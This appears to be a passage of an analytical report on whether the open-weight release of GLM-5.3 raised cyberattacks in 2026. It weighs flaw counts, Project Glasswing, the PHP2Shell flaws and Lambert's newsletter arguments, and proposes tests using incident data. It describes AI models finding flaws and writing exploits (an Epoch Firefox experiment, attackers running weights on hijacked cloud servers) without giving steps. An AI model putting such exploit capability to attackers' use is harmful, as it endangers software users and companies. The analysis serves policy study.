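Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reported that the number recorded in 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than double the figure for all of 2025. The 2025 total was therefore below 50,000, or at most about 4,200 a month. If the monthly rate had not risen until GLM-5.3's weights came out, the first eight months of 2026 would have produced at most about 33,000 records, and the other 67,000 or more would have had to appear in ten or eleven weeks, at more than six times the earlier rate. It is far more likely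 that the monthly rate was already rising before the release.

Project Glasswing is a good candidate for what drove the surge. Under this programme, Anthropic gave trusted defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview in April, and they found more than 10,000 flaws. VulnCheck, a security company, credits AI with most of the year's surge. Flaws also become public well after somebody finds them. Many researchers give a software maker 90 days to prepare a fix, so a flaw that became public on 21 October after the full 90 days would have been reported to the maker on 23 July, when nobody outside Z.ai had GLM-5.3's weights.

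The same problem applies to some flaws that people did find with Z.ai's models. On launch day, Z.ai opened a public register of flaws that its GLM models had found. Noze counted 2,436 entries on 18 August, 53 public and 2,383 still under embargo, and eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) put the number of affected projects at 269. As the embargoes end, more of these flaws will become public, perhaps with GLM-5.3's name attached. But Z.ai found them before it released the weights, so it could have found them all without the release.

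The number of flaws that attackers use is a better measure of harm than the number on record. VulnCheck puts the exploited share at about 1.4 percent and reports that it has stayed near that level. Because the total number of recorded flaws grew, a steady share means more exploited flaws, though people can easily mistake it for evidence that attacks did not increase. At 1.4 percent, 100,000 flaws include about 1,400 that attackers used, and fewer than 50,000 include fewer than 700, so exploitation at least doubled by this measure.

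The doubling does not point to GLM-5.3 either, because most of it could have happened before September. In a count of exploited flaws, a flaw that one spy used once also has the same weight as a flaw that criminals used against 10,000 companies. The figure for recent flaws is incomplete, because a flaw is counted only after someone notices an attack that used it.

### From a flaw to an attack

PHP2Shell caused real disruption. Word of the flaws leaked before the fixes were ready, and the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reported that by 26 October attacks had succeeded against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but no mass exploitation had come to light.

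The decoys show that someone had a working exploit within five days of the fixes, but not how that person got it. A skilled hacker could have written it unaided, or someone could have used GLM-5.2, a closed model or GLM-5.3. If the researcher kept the attackers' code, other people could test whether the older models can produce it.

The release could also have contributed to the disruption without any attack taking place. Many people feared that attackers using AI would exploit flaws faster than they could be repaired. If the operators of a website restricted access partly because they knew that anyone could now run GLM-5.3, the release helped cause the outage. Only the operators could confirm that this was one of their reasons.

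Closed models and open weights could jointly cause a later attack. For example, auditors use a closed model to find a flaw, the developer publishes a fix, and an attacker uses GLM-5.3 to turn the fix into an exploit before everyone has installed the update. Epoch's results on Firefox make the last step plausible. The attacker would have had no fix to learn from without the audit, and might not have finished in time without a capable model. Such opportunities increase as defenders find more flaws, and there were plenty that autumn. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) reported that Microsoft fixed more flaws in October than in any earlier full year.

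This is the most likely way for the release to have added to attacks, but we lack evidence that it did. On 29 October the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals while it investigated a suspected theft of billions of dollars. The timing is consistent with GLM-5.3 having played a part, but Lambert points out that the cryptocurrency industry has a long history of large thefts, so it is a poor guide to whether AI has caused new harm. The Japanese institute mentions reports of attackers who installed open-weight models on cloud computers they had hijacked. The victim of a hijacking may later find the weights on the machine, so some private use does leave a trace, though the trace won't necessarily reveal the attacker's targets.

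### Lambert's argument

*Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* appeared in Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects AI, in April 2026, just after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Lambert argued that people had wrongly expected disaster from open models before, when OpenAI withheld the weights of GPT-2 in 2019 and when it released GPT-4 in 2023. He also argued that an open model as strong as Mythos would be expensive to run, guessing that it might need about 100 high-end graphics chips, at roughly $10,000 a day. He concluded that such tools would strengthen the best attackers without arming "every teenager connected to the internet".

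The cost argument is much weaker for GLM-5.3, which has 753 billion parameters, less than a tenth of the 8 trillion that Lambert assumed. At one byte each, the weights take up about 753 gigabytes. They fit on ten of those chips with a little room to spare, which costs about $1,000 a day at Lambert's price per chip. Most teenagers still can't afford that, but many criminal groups can, and people who hijack a company's cloud account don't pay at all.

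In early October Lambert went further, arguing that GLM-5.3 was "the model that crosses that threshold of capability" and that there was little public evidence that much had changed, although its weights had been public for over a month. Lambert inferred that the world would have been "more or less fine", despite a clear increase in security incidents, if Mythos itself had leaked in April. The people warning about open weights had in effect made a falsifiable prediction of unprecedented harm, which looked likely to fail.

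Lambert later quoted some of the warnings. Rob Wiblin, host of the *80,000 Hours* podcast, had said in April that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states "would be an actual disaster". Anthropic had written that the fallout from the spread of such abilities "could be severe". The writer Zvi Mowshowitz had expected chaos if attackers got the model. Another warning was more directly about open weights. On 17 August Greg Brockman, president of Z.ai's competitor OpenAI, linked to GLM-5.3's launch page and warned that open-weight models this good at hacking would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape".

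Brockman and Lambert disagree less than the tone suggests, since both expected an acceleration. Lawfare had published the view that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is an unwinnable battle and that governments should concentrate on defending their systems. That view fits with either position. If it is correct, a release can change when attackers get an ability but not whether they get it.

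The quiet month is good evidence against the strongest warnings, since nobody could have missed the collapse of a country's networks, but weak evidence about ordinary break-ins. Suppose half of all break-ins become public within four months, and investigators identify the model used in one in ten of those. After five weeks, at most 18 percent of break-ins would be public, and fewer than 2 percent would be publicly linked to a model. If attackers had used GLM-5.3 in 50 break-ins, there would be about a 40 percent chance that no report mentioned it. With 500 break-ins, at least one report would almost certainly have mentioned it. Both assumptions are invented, but they suggest that there could have been dozens of break-ins with GLM-5.3, though not hundreds.

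A more serious problem with Lambert's inference about April is its baseline. Defenders had nearly five months to work with Mythos Preview before GLM-5.3's weights came out, whereas in April they had had none. A calm September is therefore weak evidence of what attackers would have done with the same ability before anyone had made repairs. Lambert recognized in April that this mattered, asking in the newsletter how much people could clean up with months of private access to the model.

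People disagree about how much the head start helped. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reported VulnCheck's critical count of Anthropic's public ledger, which listed 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to the software's maintainers. If most of those 4,866 were unfixed, the systems that GLM-5.3's users faced in September were not much safer than those of April, and Lambert's comparison is better than it first appears. But the ledger may undercount fixes, because maintainers can fix a flaw without reporting the fix.

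GLM-5.3 may also be weaker than Mythos Preview. It was 6 to 7 months behind the closed models on the index that Barry used. Counting back from August, that puts it level with the best closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview. If it is weaker, a calm month after its release understates the harm a leak of Mythos would have done.

The warnings also have faults. Wiblin and Mowshowitz were discussing Mythos in April, so a prediction about GLM-5.3 in September is partly Lambert's reconstruction of what they meant. The words "disaster", "severe" and "chaos" have no date or number attached, and neither does "fine", so almost any autumn could have confirmed or refuted them.

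Lambert admitted as much on 30 October, after the disclosures. Lambert largely stood by the earlier post but was now "nervous about it", wrote that "fine" needed a definition, and gave more credit to those safety researchers who had described a new period of instability in measured terms. Lambert now expected an expensive, forced change in how people maintain software. That is different from public infrastructure failing, which had not happened.

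Lambert was right to be less confident, but the disclosures were a poor reason. Researchers had found the PHP flaws with other companies' models, and a disclosure is not an attack. The first post had relied on too little evidence, a month of silence, and a month of bad news about closed-model audits was also too little to count against it. Epoch's Firefox experiment, which Lambert also discusses, is much better evidence because it shows GLM-5.3 itself doing something criminals would want to do. Lambert notes that the exploit is only one of several steps, since the attacker would still have to get people to visit the malicious page.

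### Two weeks as a natural experiment

Customers could use GLM-5.3 only as a hosted service until about the end of August. In principle, a change in attacks then could show what access to the weights added beyond access to the service, which is the comparison in the bottom row of the ExploitGym table.

Two weeks is too short a period to reliably detect a small rise in attacks. If investigators recorded 100 relevant attacks in the two weeks before the weights came out, random variation alone would make the next two weeks' count differ by about 14. They would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real increase only if the underlying rate rose to about 144 attacks per two weeks. If 5 percent of attackers started using the weights immediately and doubled their output, the rate would rise only to 105.

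Access also changed too gradually for a clean comparison. Security partners had the model before subscribers did, Flash's weights apparently came out during the gap, and DeepSeek had updated V4 Pro the day before the announcement. Weak safeguards also complicate the test. If Z.ai's service already let people do what Epoch did, attackers may have gained so little from the weights that even a much longer gap would show no effect on the total. That result would be evidence about the effect of releasing the weights, but it wouldn't show that GLM-5.3 was harmless.

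The gap is more useful for individual cases. Anyone outside Z.ai who used the full model in mid-August did so through a service or a partner's access, so records of that use should exist. Z.ai could look for accounts that were used for suspicious exploit work until the weights came out. Some of those customers would have lost interest, but if many left at once, that would suggest attackers were moving to private copies. This would be evidence of substitution, and the harm the release added would then depend on what those people did in private that Z.ai would have prevented.

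### What would decide the case

The companies that help victims after a break-in probably hold the most valuable evidence. They would need to search their cases from September to early November, before attackers could use Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights instead, for exploit code, saved conversations or model files. Suppose they recovered working exploits in 200 cases and traced ten to GLM-5.3. If GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 repeatedly failed to reproduce eight of the ten, and the attackers had run GLM-5.3's weights privately or through a third party, the release was probably necessary for about eight of the 200 break-ins, or 4 percent. Without the release, those attackers might still have used Z.ai's own service, so the investigators would also have to ask whether Z.ai would have stopped them.

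Epoch's results suggest a more specific test of the overall attack rate than comparing attacks before and after August. GLM-5.3 could attack recent versions of Firefox but not Chrome. If criminals were using it in the same way, attacks on newly fixed flaws in September and October should have risen more for Firefox than for Chrome, and perhaps fallen after Mozilla's repair on 27 October. The time between when a fix was published and the first known attack should also have shortened. A simultaneous rise in attacks on both browsers would point to another cause, such as better closed models or more published fixes.

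Mozilla and Google may already have some of these figures. Firefox has about 200 million users, so a large campaign against them should have left signs. But a spy who used the exploit against a handful of people would probably not show up in either company's data.
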